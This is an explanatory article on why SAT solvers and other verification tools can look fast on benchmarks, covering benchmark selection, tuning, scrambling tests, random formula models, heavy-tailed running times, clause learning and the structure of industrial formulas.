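# When safety checking tools look efficient only because the benchmarks suit them

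## How checking tools work and why test results may not carry over

A checking tool is a program or method that decides whether a system has a stated property. Engineers use them to check whether a circuit computes the right function, a program can crash, or a plan reaches its goal. More recently, researchers have built them for AI systems, for example to show that small changes to an image cannot change a neural network's answer, or to find a behaviour that someone has hidden in a language model. Some checking tools, called verifiers, aim to prove the answer, while others infer it statistically from samples or measurements.

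Developers compare these tools on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test problems, and many verifiers run fast on them. Theory gives little reason to expect this speed, because most of the problems verifiers solve are intractable in the worst case. On some inputs, every known method may need more time than any computer could provide. Whether a verifier will also be fast on a new system depends on why it was fast on the benchmark, which running times alone don't show.

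### The question and the three answers

A verifier receives an instance, which is one specific question, such as whether a given circuit meets its specification or whether a given neural network has a certain property. It can report that the property holds, report that it fails, or leave the question undecided. When it reports a failure, it normally supplies a counterexample, such as an input on which the circuit gives the wrong output. It leaves the question undecided when it stops early, crashes, runs out of memory or reaches the timeout, the limit after which the user ends the run. These events look much the same to the user, and none is evidence for or against the property.

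Much of this work relies on the satisfiability problem (SAT), which asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. A program that answers this question is called a SAT solver. To check a circuit, an engineer writes a formula that means "on this input, the circuit and its specification disagree", with the input bits among the variables. If the solver finds values that make the formula true, those values include an input on which the circuit is wrong. If no such values exist, the circuit is right on every input.

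Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, gave a formula small enough to solve by hand. It has four clauses, which must all be true at once: (x₁ or x₂), (x₁ or not x₂), (not x₁ or x₂), (not x₁ or not x₂). A simple solver tries x₁ = true. This makes the first two clauses true, but the third then requires x₂ to be true and the fourth requires it to be false, so this branch fails. With x₁ = false, the first two clauses conflict in the same way. Both branches fail, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Without the fourth clause, the solver would have found the solution x₁ = x₂ = true.

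A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it would decide every instance given unlimited time. Neither quality guarantees that a tool is useful. A program that answers "undecided" to everything is sound, and a program that tries every input to a circuit one by one is both sound and complete but may take longer than a lifetime to finish.

A SAT solver's answers can be checked without trusting the solver. Anyone can check a satisfying assignment by plugging it into the formula, and a solver that answers "unsatisfiable" can supply a proof for a small, separate, formally verified program to check. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, relied on these checks when they had an AI coding agent write hundreds of SAT solvers. One of those solvers lost a minus sign whenever the sign fell on the boundary of its 64-kilobyte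 reading buffer, so it worked on a different formula from the one in the file. The proof checker rejected its answer. Statistical tools generally lack such a check, and a statistical audit can finish promptly with a wrong answer, whereas a formal tool usually fails by running out of time.

### Worst-case cost and easy instances

A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments. For n = 100 that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a machine that tried a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. Real solvers skip nearly all of this work on most formulas people give them. But a tool's worst case is the most time or memory it needs on any instance of a given size, and no known SAT algorithm is guaranteed to avoid blow-up, meaning exponential growth of time or memory.

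The theoretical reason is that SAT is NP-complete. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input. For SAT, the certificate is a satisfying assignment. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be efficiently translated into it. A fast algorithm for all of SAT would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. That would mean P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

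But the theorem is about algorithms that must handle every formula. It sets no minimum time for any particular formula and doesn't show what share of formulas is hard. An NP-complete problem can have infinitely many easy instances. If no clause has more than two terms, as in Hooker's example, a well-known method decides the formula in time proportional to its length, even with a million variables.

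How hard a formula is to solve depends partly on the tool. Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). They guess values, follow the consequences, and when they reach a dead end, add a clause recording the cause so that the search doesn't repeat it. Green and colleagues give the example of parity constraints, which state whether an odd or even number of certain variables is true. CDCL can need exponentially long proofs to refute a set of these constraints, while Gauss-Jordan elimination, the textbook method for solving systems of linear equations, settles them in polynomial time. On a benchmark full of parity constraints, CDCL would look hopeless and Gauss-Jordan elimination would appear to solve SAT, even though it cannot handle any other kind of constraint.

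### What an average hides

Suppose a benchmark has 100 instances. A verifier finishes 99 of them in 1 second each and needs a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, for the last. The median time is 1 second. The mean is (99 × 1 + 1,000,000) / 100, or about 10,001 seconds, nearly all of it due to one instance. (Statisticians call running times heavy-tailed when rare, enormous values dominate in this way.)

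Testers don't wait eleven days for a benchmark run to finish, so they set a timeout and must then decide how to score unfinished runs. SAT competitions use the PAR-2 score, which counts a solved instance as its actual time and an unsolved one as twice the timeout. With a timeout of 100 seconds, 99 instances solved in one second each and one left unfinished give an average score of (99 × 1 + 200) / 100 = 2.99 seconds. The average would still be 2.99 if the last instance took a billion seconds, or if the verifier could never finish it. The score also depends on the timeout. It would be 12.99 at the 600 seconds that Green and colleagues used, and 100.99 at the 5,000 seconds of the 2017 SAT Competition. PAR-2 serves its purpose of ranking solvers by speed and number of instances solved together, but it doesn't estimate how long the next instance will take.

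The benchmark may also contain no hard instances. If 1% of the instances in a large population are hard and a tester draws 50 at random, the chance of missing every hard one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The tester needs 299 instances to bring that chance below 5%. This calculation assumes that future instances are also drawn at random from the same population. Someone who wants the check to fail and knows how to produce hard instances can submit only those, and a random sample of any size from the population cannot be used to estimate the share of hard instances among that person's submissions.

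### Selection, tuning and shared structure

Benchmarks are rarely random samples. A benchmark can suit a tool because people kept instances that some tool could solve (selection), because developers adapted the tool to instances they already knew (tuning), or because the instances share a feature that makes them easy (shared structure). The cause affects whether results carry over to new instances. Selection leaves out hard instances that already existed. A tuned tool may do no better on new instances than it did before tuning. Speed that comes from shared structure carries over to new instances that have the same structure.

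Hooker's paper is the classic statement of how the selection of test problems and the tuning of algorithms reinforce each other. Test problems tend to first appear in papers that announce a new algorithm, and those papers would not have been published if the algorithm had done badly on most of the problems. So problems that existing algorithms handle well are more likely to become standard. A method with different strengths then does poorly on the standard problems, and its inventor is less likely to think it a success or to get it published. Developers also have no reason to choose parameter settings that do badly on these problems. In Hooker's words, "problems begin to design algorithms". None of this requires dishonesty, and Hooker accuses no one of it.

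Benchmark organizers can also select problems openly and for a sensible reason. In *The QBF Gallery 2023*, Heisinger, Pulina and Seidl (2026) describe how they assembled test problems for solvers of quantified Boolean formulas, an extension of SAT with "for all" and "there exists". They wanted formulas "neither too hard nor too easy", since a formula that no solver can solve does little to tell the solvers apart. They discarded any formula that all solvers finished in under a second. From 518 submissions in the most common format, they kept 130, of which 27 remained unsolved. This is a mild case of selection, because the filter also removed easy formulas and let some very hard ones through.

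*A Framework for Generating Informative Benchmark Instances* (Dang, Akgün and colleagues, 2022) goes further with constraint solvers, programs that look for values satisfying a list of restrictions. It describes a system that generates candidate instances and can keep only those that a chosen solver finishes within a set range of times. On such a collection, the solver is guaranteed to succeed, and its running times mostly reflect the range the experimenters picked. The system can also search for instances that are easy for one solver and hard for another. This is a better use of selection because it can reveal groups of instances on which a generally strong solver does badly, which a fixed benchmark would reveal only by luck.

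In *Vibe-Coded and Tuned*, Janota and Jakubův (2026) had AI agents write primo, a solver for logical formulas containing linear inequalities over the real numbers. An automatic search then looked for the best settings among 8,640 combinations, scoring them on 473 of the 1,753 instances in the standard library. Tuning alone lifted primo from below two leading solvers to above them, but with a 30-second timeout, most of its gain over the stronger of the two came from a single family of instances. With a 1,200-second timeout, its PAR-2 score was 28% better than before tuning. A similar pattern held on instances that the search had not used, so the settings did not fit only the 473 formulas. However, these instances come from the same library, so they are weaker evidence of how primo would perform on inequalities from a new source.

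Gains from tuning on one set of benchmarks sometimes carry over to another. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) reports on SATLUTION, a system that improves SAT solvers by having AI repeatedly rewrite their code. SATLUTION used only solvers and instances from the 2024 SAT Competition, and the resulting solvers beat the 2025 winners on the 2025 instances. Those instances were new, though not very different from the previous year's.

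The solvers of Green and colleagues are a nearly pure case of exploiting shared structure. They took 189 families of formulas, each with a common origin, and had a coding agent write a solver for each family using 80% of its formulas, holding back the rest for testing. Many of the resulting solvers do not search in the usual way. One recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and refutes them by counting, because the constraints require more rooks than the rows can hold. On the held-back formulas, the specialised solvers beat the best of four competition winners in 121 families and were on average 12 times as fast, or 5 times as fast when the time spent checking the answers was included. Outside its own family, a specialised solver mostly returns "unknown" at once, and only 27 of them attempted more than half of the other families.

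The worst failure came in a family of graph-colouring formulas, only one of which had been shuffled, with its variables renamed and its clauses reordered. That formula happened to be among the held-back instances, so the agent had no similar example to work from, and the specialist scored 10,000 times worse than the ordinary solver. Because the timeout caps the penalty at 1,200 seconds per instance, the ordinary solver must have averaged about a tenth of a second. Without the shuffled formula, the specialist was 14 times faster than the ordinary solver. Specialists for other families handled shuffled formulas when their training instances included some, but this one had come to depend on a regularity in how people had written the formulas, unrelated to what they mean.

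A narrow tool of this kind is legitimate. A general solver built from more than a hundred specialized prototype solvers won the SAT track of the 2026 SAT Competition. Its users gain a lot on formulas from familiar families, but the benchmark is much weaker evidence of how it will perform on other formulas.

### Varying the test problems on purpose

Hooker proposed replacing races between programs with controlled experiments. A race shows which program is faster but not why, because the programs differ in dozens of ways. In a controlled experiment, the tester generates problems that differ in one chosen feature, holds the rest constant and measures the effect. The paper's example is the rule a SAT solver uses to pick its next variable. According to one theory, good rules lead to subproblems that are likely to be satisfiable. According to another, good rules simplify the subproblems most. Experiments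 on plain solvers that differed only in the rule refuted the first theory and were consistent with the second. These solvers were slower than the best published ones, so the study would have been judged worthless as a race.

Brglez, Li and Stallmann (2002), in *The Role of a Skeptic Agent in Testing and Benchmarking*, proposed a test that changes even less. It uses a "skeptic", a milder counterpart to complexity theory's imaginary "adversary", which picks the worst possible input for an algorithm. The skeptic takes an existing formula and produces equivalent versions by renaming the variables, swapping the roles of true and false for some of them, and reordering the clauses and the terms within them. These changes are semantics-preserving, meaning they don't alter the correct answer. They argued that a good solver should take roughly the same time on every version.

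The solvers of the day took very different times on equivalent versions of the same formula. The test formula hole10 encodes the false claim that eleven pigeons can fit into ten holes without sharing. On the file as distributed, a solver named chaff took 47 seconds and its rival sato took 99. On 32 equivalent versions, chaff averaged 451 seconds and sato 181, which reversed their ranking. Both solvers took longer on every one of the 32 than on the original, so the original order of the file had been helping them. Across all their experiments, Brglez and colleagues found that the slowest version took from 2 to more than 1,000 times as long as the fastest. On one satisfiable formula with 250 variables, sato's times ranged from 0.13 to 678 seconds.

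The test may be unfair, because shuffling removes information that a user's formula would normally contain. People who encode a real problem tend to number related variables together, and solvers may base their first guesses on that order. In *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs*, Biere and Heule (2019) tested seven newer solvers on 20 scrambled variants of each of 849 competition formulas. Scrambling still had a substantial effect on individual solvers. Lightly reordering the clauses let one solver solve ten more formulas than it had in their original form, a gain of the size that papers often present as progress. But the rankings hardly changed, so the reversal on hole10 is a poor guide to today's competition results.

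Biere and Heule also noticed that the solvers were more sensitive to scrambling on the 2016 competition formulas, which most of their developers had probably used for tuning, than on the 2017 formulas. They suggest overfitting as a possible cause but allow that it could be coincidence. They also concluded that scrambling alone will not make evaluations robust. Scrambling can expose a tool that has been tuned to the way particular files are written, but it cannot bring back the hard instances that selection left out, because a scrambled benchmark contains the same formulas under other names. It also doesn't remove shared structure in what the formulas mean, since renaming the variables in a parity constraint leaves it a parity constraint. To learn how a tool behaves without that structure, a tester has to find or build formulas that lack it.

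## Random logic formulas and an early result that depended on the sample

Drawing formulas at random keeps human habits out of them, but how they are drawn can also make them easy to solve. In an early example from SAT research, Goldberg (1979), in *Average Case Complexity of the Satisfiability Problem*, found that a simple version of the Davis-Putnam procedure, a standard search method for SAT, takes only polynomial time on average. Goldberg, Purdom and Brown (1982) extended the analysis in *Average time analyses of simplified Davis-Putnam procedures*. These results made an NP-complete problem look easy on average. Franco and Paull (1983), in *Probabilistic analysis of the Davis Putnam procedure for solving the satisfiability problem*, then showed that the result came from how the formulas were drawn and had little to do with the procedure.

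### The Davis-Putnam procedure

Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam published the original procedure in 1960. Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland soon replaced the step that used the most memory with a search. "Davis-Putnam" now usually means this later version, which today's clause-learning solvers are based on.

The procedure works on a list of clauses made of literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. Whenever it gives a variable a value, it deletes every clause that this makes true and removes the literals that this makes false from the other clauses. It then applies the first of these rules that fits, and repeats:

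1. If no clauses remain, the formula is satisfiable.
2. If a clause has no literals left, the current choices have failed.
3. If a clause has one literal left, make that literal true (unit propagation).
4. If a variable appears only plain or only negated, give it the value that satisfies all its clauses (the pure-literal rule).
5. Otherwise, pick a variable and try one value. If that fails, try the other (splitting).

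One example formula has the five clauses (x₁ or x₂), (not x₁ or x₃), (not x₁ or not x₃), (not x₂ or x₃), and (x₂ or not x₃ or x₄). The variable x₄ never appears negated, so the procedure makes it true and deletes the last clause. No other rule applies to the remaining four clauses, so the procedure splits on x₁. If x₁ is true, the second clause shrinks to x₃ and the third to not x₃, so this choice fails. If x₁ is false, the first clause shrinks to x₂. Unit propagation then makes x₂ and x₃ true, and no clauses remain. The search took two branches, where a branch is one path of choices that ends in a solution or a dead end.

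Mathematicians first analysed versions with fewer rules. The simplest version that Purdom describes in *Average Time for the Full Pure Literal Rule* takes the variables in a fixed order and uses only the pure-literal rule and splitting. A polynomial average is more surprising for such a crude program than for the full procedure.

### Two ways to draw a formula

Monasson writes in *A generating function method for the average-case analysis of DPLL* that the early work concentrated on formulas whose clauses vary in length. In these formulas, each literal enters each clause independently, with a fixed probability.

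Suppose a formula has 20 variables and 100 clauses, and each variable enters a clause plain, negated or not at all, with probability 1/3 each. An average clause then has about 13 literals, only one of which has to be true. If we choose each variable's value by tossing a coin, the resulting guess fails a clause only if every variable is either absent from it or present with the wrong sign. Each variable has a 2/3 chance of this, so the guess fails the clause with probability (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.0003. It satisfies all 100 clauses with probability (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰, or about 97%.

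If every clause instead has exactly three literals, on three different variables, a random guess makes all three false with probability 1/8, so it satisfies 100 clauses with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰, about 1.6 in a million. The 20 variables have 1,048,576 possible assignments. On average, about 1,017,500 of them satisfy a formula from the first model, and fewer than two satisfy a formula from the second. The gap widens with size. With 40 variables and 200 clauses, a random guess succeeds about 99.998% of the time in the first model and about 2.5 times in a trillion in the second.

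Franco (1984), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Algorithms for NP-complete Problems*, analysed two simple programs. One only guesses assignments until one works, and the other only looks for an empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. In the model with varying clause lengths, one or the other almost always solves large formulas, except in a narrow range of settings. Neither program works when the clause length and the ratio of clauses to variables are fixed. Franco concluded that the result for varying clause lengths has little practical meaning.

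In *Algorithms for the Satisfiability (SAT) Problem*, Gu, Purdom and colleagues give the boundaries of the narrow range. For large formulas with m clauses, a random guess almost always works if the average clause length is above 2 ln m, and the formula almost always contains an empty clause if the average is below ln m. For 100 clauses, these limits are 9.2 and 4.6. The example above has an average of 13.3, well into the region where guessing works. If each of the 20 variables instead enters a clause with probability 0.1, the clause is empty with probability 0.9²⁰, about 0.12, and a formula of 100 clauses almost certainly contains an empty one.

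This explains why the formulas were easy, but it doesn't replace Goldberg's proof. A method can be fast on nearly every formula and still take exponential time on average. Gu and colleagues give the example of a set of n¹⁰⁰ formulas in which one takes time 2ⁿ and each of the others takes time proportional to n. For large n, that one formula dominates the average. Guessing alone doesn't give a good average time for the same reason. But a search that first sets all the variables to default values, then branches only on clauses those values don't satisfy, does run in polynomial average time in the region where guesses usually work.

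Researchers knew that the model was unrealistic. Purdom listed its defects: clauses can be empty, can duplicate each other, or can contain both a variable and its negation, and people seldom submit such formulas to a solver. In the model's defence, Purdom noted that most of these features appear in the smaller formulas that a solver creates as it searches. Researchers favoured the model mainly because they could analyse it mathematically. Setting a variable leaves the distribution of clauses nearly unchanged, which keeps the sums manageable, and researchers had analysed more SAT algorithms on this model than on any other. This bias differs from the one Hooker criticised, in which benchmarks favour problems that existing algorithms can solve.

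### Fixed-length clauses and the hardness peak

Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, looked for random formulas hard enough to serve as a benchmark. They found them by fixing the length of the clauses and varying the ratio of clauses to variables. In random 3-SAT, where each clause has three literals, the Davis-Putnam procedure needed the most computation at about 4.3 clauses per variable. Formulas with much lower or higher ratios were easier.

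The peak falls where formulas change from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable, which researchers call a phase transition by analogy with freezing or boiling. With few clauses, many assignments work and the search soon finds one. Wrong choices quickly lead to contradictions when there are many clauses. Near the transition, solutions are rare or absent, and the search has to set many variables before a wrong choice produces a contradiction.

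The average number of solutions gives an upper limit for the transition. A formula with n variables and αn clauses has 2ⁿ(7/8)^(αn) solutions on average, which falls below one when α exceeds ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. The observed transition is lower, at about 4.3, because between these two values a few formulas with very many solutions keep the average above one while most formulas have none.

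Formulas above the transition are easier than those near it, but they are still hard. Monasson recounts that Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that, at any fixed ratio in the unsatisfiable region, the Davis-Putnam procedure almost always needs exponentially many steps as the number of variables, n, grows. In *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF Formulas*, Beame, Karp and colleagues showed how slowly the running time falls as the ratio rises. For three-literal clauses, a simple version of the procedure that takes the variables in a fixed order needs time of roughly 2 to the power of a constant times n/Δ, where Δ is the number of clauses per variable. Doubling Δ halves the exponent, but the time becomes polynomial only when Δ grows almost in proportion to n. So the hardness in these experiments wasn't due just to the particular programs or small formulas that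 the experimenters used.

### Extremely hard formulas in an easy class

Formulas from the older model were still considered easy even after researchers repaired it by rejecting empty clauses and clauses with one literal. John Hooker contributed 50 formulas from the repaired model to a public collection. According to the University of British Columbia's page for them, *Randomly generated instances*, they tend to be much easier than random 3-SAT.

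In *Easy problems are sometimes hard*, Gent and Walsh (1994) tested how well deserved this reputation was. They generated formulas with 100 variables from the repaired model, 1,000 at each of 30 ratios of clauses to variables, and counted the branches that the Davis-Putnam procedure searched. The typical formula was very easy. Even at the worst ratio, 4.0, the median was nine branches, and the hardest formula there took 623. But at a ratio of 2.6, where 99.4% of the formulas were satisfiable and the median was at most two branches, one formula took 9,471 branches.

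Gent and Walsh also ran a version without the pure-literal rule. It needed 350,163,776 branches for one satisfiable formula with 100 variables, which took their computer about a week. The same program needed considerably fewer branches in total for a thousand 100-variable formulas from the hard region of random 3-SAT.

Larger formulas had more extreme outliers. With 150 variables, the worst formula took 981,018 branches, again at a ratio of 2.6, while the worst at the ratio with the highest median took 8,982. The Jeroslow-Wang heuristic, a better rule for choosing the next variable, delayed the effect to larger formulas but did not remove it. With 250 variables and 5,000 formulas at each ratio, the highest median was six branches and the worst formula took 907,614.

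Random 3-SAT has such outliers too, but they are rarer. Gent and Walsh drew 100,000 formulas at each ratio to find them. With 50 variables, the worst formula took 98,996 branches at a ratio of 2.0, where every formula drawn was satisfiable. If one formula in 100,000 is this hard, a tester who draws 1,000 has about a 1% chance of seeing one. Gent and Walsh (1996) later reported the same variability in several classes of random formulas, and Tad Hogg and Colin Williams observed a similar effect in graph colouring.

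Gent and Walsh point out that the theorems about polynomial average time don't cover the repaired model, so these experiments don't contradict them. The experiments show that people can consider a class of formulas easy because its median formula is easy, even though a few of its formulas are harder than any in the class they consider hard.

### Heavy tails and restarts

The 350-million-branch formula took so many branches mainly because of one unlucky choice. At the first split, the program gave a variable a value that appears in no solution, and it used all but one of its branches to prove this value wrong. When Gent and Walsh shuffled the formula, the same program solved more than half of the shuffled copies on its first branch. The dead-end subproblem could also be proved unsolvable in only two branches, but the program usually missed that proof.

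Running times of this kind have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than exponentially as t grows, for instance in proportion to 1/t. With 1/t, runs longer than a thousand branches are only ten times as common as runs longer than ten thousand, and each tenfold range of lengths adds about the same amount to the mean. The measured mean therefore keeps jumping as the sample grows.

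If the length of a run depends on the solver's random choices, the solver can stop a long run and start again with different ones. Suppose a run finishes within c branches with probability q. A solver that restarts after every c branches needs 1/q runs on average, so it explores at most c/q branches on average. Gent and Walsh tried the full procedure on 500 shuffled copies of the dead-end subproblem. The mean was 4,550 branches, but 10% of the copies took ten or fewer. Restarting after ten branches would therefore take at most about 10/0.1 = 100 branches on average, about 45 times fewer than letting every run finish. Kautz and Selman's review of progress on ten challenges for SAT research includes their own work on randomized restarts of this kind.

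Short runs were rarer on a larger formula. For the dead-end subproblem of the worst 250-variable formula, only 7% of the shuffled copies finished in fewer than 1,000 branches, so the same calculation gives a limit of about 14,000 branches. Restarts help even less with unsatisfiable formulas near the phase transition, where the times for different shuffles of a random 3-SAT formula varied only about tenfold, compared with ten-thousandfold at a ratio of 2.0. If every proof is long, a solver that always restarts after the same number of branches may never finish, so it must increase that number as it goes to remain complete.

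### Formulas with a hidden solution

Local search solvers start with a value for every variable and change one value at a time, trying to reduce the number of false clauses. They can never prove that a formula has no solution, so a run that finds nothing leaves the question undecided. To measure how often such a solver misses a solution, a tester needs hard formulas that are known to be satisfiable. In *Generating Satisfiable Problem Instances*, Achlioptas, Gomes and colleagues describe the shortage of such formulas as a major difficulty in evaluating local search.

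The tester could draw random formulas and keep those that a complete solver proves satisfiable, but this limits the benchmark to formulas the complete solver can finish. Filtering with a local search solver is worse, because that solver is then bound to succeed on every formula left, as on the filtered collections of Dang and colleagues. Suppose 1,000 of the formulas are satisfiable and the solver finds solutions for 700. The filter discards the other 300 along with the unsatisfiable ones, and a rival that could have solved all 1,000 can at best tie on the remaining 700.

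Another way is to choose an assignment in advance and draw only clauses that it satisfies. This guarantees a solution at any size, but the clauses reveal information about the assignment. The three variables in a clause can have eight combinations of signs, and the hidden assignment rules out one. The other seven contain 21 literals, 12 of which agree with the assignment, so a literal agrees with probability 4/7 instead of 1/2. Setting each variable to the sign it has most often would get about 70% of the variables right at 4.3 clauses per variable and about 99% at 100. Achlioptas, Jia and Moore found in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments* that these formulas tend to be relatively easy, and that the hidden assignment attracts several kinds of algorithm more strongly as the number of clauses per variable grows.

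To fix this, they hide two opposite assignments, so that each variable is true in one and false in the other. This rules out two of the eight sign combinations. The other six contain 18 literals, and nine agree with each assignment, so counting signs no longer helps. Their theory and experiments suggest that both Davis-Putnam solvers and local search take exponential time on the resulting formulas.

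Parity constraints also remove the bias, but Gauss-Jordan elimination solves them in polynomial time. To require that an odd number of x₁, x₂ and x₃ be true, a tester writes four clauses: (x₁ or x₂ or x₃), (x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃), (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃), (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃). Every variable appears twice plain and twice negated. The tester can hide a solution by choosing odd or even for each constraint so that the solution satisfies it. Changing any one variable in a satisfied constraint breaks it, so a local search solver gets little guidance about which way to move and can get stuck.

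### Random formulas and real ones

An engineer might object that these results don't matter, because nobody needs to solve random formulas. Gu and colleagues report experiments that strongly suggest little correlation between a solver's performance on random formulas and on practical ones. Local search beat complete solvers on some random formulas but could lose to them on formulas from applications. They also attributed the sharp boundary between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas to the random models, and nobody had yet observed it in practical formulas. Gu and colleagues put the limit for complete solvers on hard random 3-SAT at a few hundred variables. A few years later, Kautz and Selman reported that solvers routinely handled hardware verification problems with up to a million variables.

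The objection holds for the peak at 4.3, which doesn't predict how long a formula from a circuit will take. But it applies equally to the formulas behind Goldberg's result, so an engineer who accepts it can't use them as evidence that real formulas are easy. Franco and Paull's criticism doesn't depend on either kind of random formula being realistic. Goldberg's theorem was correct, but it covered a procedure run on formulas from one particular source, and the same procedure took exponential time on formulas from a different source.

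A random model specifies exactly how its formulas are generated, so anyone can calculate how often a random guess would succeed. Nobody can write such a specification for formulas collected from industry, but a tester can still run Franco's two trivial programs on them. If guessing or looking for an empty clause solves most of the collection, a fast time on it is no evidence that a solver is good.

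## SAT solvers on formulas from industry

Engineers turn questions about circuits, programs and timetables into Boolean formulas, many of which SAT solvers can solve. As Li, Chung and colleagues note in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (2021), solvers easily handle industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables and clauses. They fail on hard random formulas a tiny fraction of that size. Most of these solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), so explaining the difference requires looking at both how CDCL works and what industrial formulas have in common.

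### Learning from a dead end

CDCL adds a learned clause whenever a branch of the Davis-Putnam search fails. It derives this clause with the resolution rule, which infers (w or u) from (v or w) and (not v or u). If v is false, w must be true to satisfy the first clause, and if v is true, u must be true to satisfy the second.

A formula adapted from lecture slides by Meel (2023) has six clauses: (x or y), (not x or not y), (a or b), (a or not b), (not a or b), (not a or not b). The last four are Hooker's contradiction under new names, and the first two have nothing to do with it. CDCL might proceed as follows:

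1. The solver guesses that x is true. The second clause then forces y to be false.
2. It guesses that a is true. The fifth clause forces b to be true, which makes the sixth clause false.
3. It resolves the false clause with the clause that forced b. From (not a or not b) and (not a or b) it gets (not a), which it adds to the formula.
4. The new clause doesn't mention x or y, so the solver undoes both guesses at once and sets a to false.
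5. The third clause now forces b to be true, which makes the fourth clause false. No guesses are left to undo, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

When a learned clause has several literals, as it usually does, the solver jumps back to the earliest point at which all but one of them are false, and unit propagation makes the remaining one true.

CDCL reached two dead ends here. The older search, if it also splits on x first, reaches four, because it finds the contradiction between a and b again after changing x. With 30 independent pairs like x and y, the older search could reach 2³¹ dead ends, about 2.1 billion, while CDCL would still reach two. This saving matters a great deal in large industrial formulas, which contain many constraints irrelevant to a given conflict.

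Solvers also need a good rule for choosing which variable to guess next. The most influential is VSIDS, introduced with the solver Chaff in 2001. *Understanding VSIDS Branching Heuristics in Conflict-Driven Clause-Learning SAT Solvers* (2015) explains that VSIDS gives every variable a score, raises the scores of variables involved in recent conflicts, lets all scores decay, and picks the variable with the highest score. The search therefore tends to stay in the part of the formula where recent conflicts occurred.

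Chaff also made propagation fast. It watches two literals in each clause and ignores the clause until one of them becomes false, so most guesses require checking only a small share of the clauses. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) trace later jumps in speed to techniques such as simplifying the formula before and during the search, and adding local search to CDCL.

### Eleven pigeons and ten holes

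None of this engineering removes the worst case. The benchmark hole10, on which chaff and sato swapped places after shuffling, is the pigeonhole formula for 11 pigeons and 10 holes. It has 110 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and a variable is true if that pigeon sits in that hole. Eleven clauses require each pigeon to sit in some hole. For each hole, 55 more clauses, one for each pair of pigeons, forbid two pigeons from sharing it. That makes 11 + 10 × 55 = 561 clauses.

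A person can refute the formula by counting, because 11 pigeons need at least 11 holes and there are only 10. Resolution has no counting step, so it has to work through cases. One resolution proof adds the pigeons one at a time and tracks only which sets of holes they could fill. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of holes for hole10 but about 10¹⁵ for 50 holes. Armin Haken proved in *The Intractability of Resolution* (1985) that the size of every resolution proof grows exponentially for these formulas. For some constant c greater than 1 and every large enough n, refuting the formula for n + 1 pigeons and n holes takes at least cⁿ clauses.

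Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016), in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*, explain why such results limit CDCL. Every learned clause comes from resolution steps like step 3 above. If a solver reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, its learned clauses and their derivations form a resolution proof. The solver therefore needs at least as many steps as the shortest such proof, whatever it guesses and whenever it restarts. Haken's theorem describes how proof length grows with the number of holes, so it doesn't predict the time for ten holes, which solvers can manage. It does show that a better guessing rule can't make large pigeonhole formulas tractable.

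A solver can avoid the limit by adding clauses that are justified by symmetry rather than resolution. Because the pigeons are interchangeable, the solver can assume that they sit in a particular order and add clauses that enforce it. This technique, called symmetry breaking, also helps in competitions. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a post by the Karlsruhe research group SAtRes, reports that the winner of the main track in 2026 combined the CDCL solver Kissat with the symmetry-breaking tool Satsuma.

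### Looking for the helpful structure

Solvers can struggle with a formula of 561 clauses yet handle industrial formulas with millions, so something about industrial formulas must make them easier. Ganesh and Vardi (2020) examined this puzzle in a book chapter, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of SAT Solvers*. In a separate column, Vardi wrote that researchers had no understanding of why the heuristics in modern solvers work so well. Researchers had developed these heuristics by trying ideas on benchmarks and keeping what helped.

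Li and colleagues divide the proposed explanations for why SAT solvers are fast on industrial formulas into rigorous and correlative ones. A rigorous explanation comes with a theorem that limits how long a formula can take to solve. A correlative one relies on a feature that is common in industrial formulas and tends to go with short running times but does not guarantee them.

One rigorous explanation for solvers' speed on industrial formulas is the backdoor, a set of variables that, once they have values, leave a formula so simple that the solver can finish it without further search. If a formula with a million variables has a backdoor of 20, a solver that knows the backdoor needs to try at most 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Some structured formulas have small backdoors, but Mull and colleagues point out that estimating backdoor size takes so much computation that nobody knows whether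 most large industrial formulas have small ones. A real solver also has to find the backdoor, or happen to assign its variables early.

Another rigorous measure is treewidth, which is low when a formula breaks into small, overlapping groups of variables arranged like a tree. Algorithms other than CDCL can solve such formulas efficiently, but Mull and colleagues cite evidence that treewidth doesn't track how fast CDCL runs.

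The best-known explanation based on correlation is community structure. A formula can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a clause. If the formula has strong community structure, the dots fall into groups with many lines inside them and few between them. A circuit might produce this pattern because its blocks do most of their work internally and exchange only a few signals.

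Researchers measure this pattern by its modularity. For each division into groups, they take the fraction of all lines that lie inside each group, subtract the square of that group's share of all line ends, and add up the results. The modularity is the highest total that any division achieves. Ten equal groups with no lines between them score 10 × (0.1 − 0.1²) = 0.9, and a single group scores 0.

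*Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) found clear communities in most industrial formulas and none in random ones. In industrial formulas, a few variables also tend to occur in very many clauses while most occur in few, a pattern that *Scale-Free Random SAT Instances* (2017) tries to reproduce in artificial formulas. However, *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) describes the correlation between running time and modularity, a measure of community structure, as only moderate.

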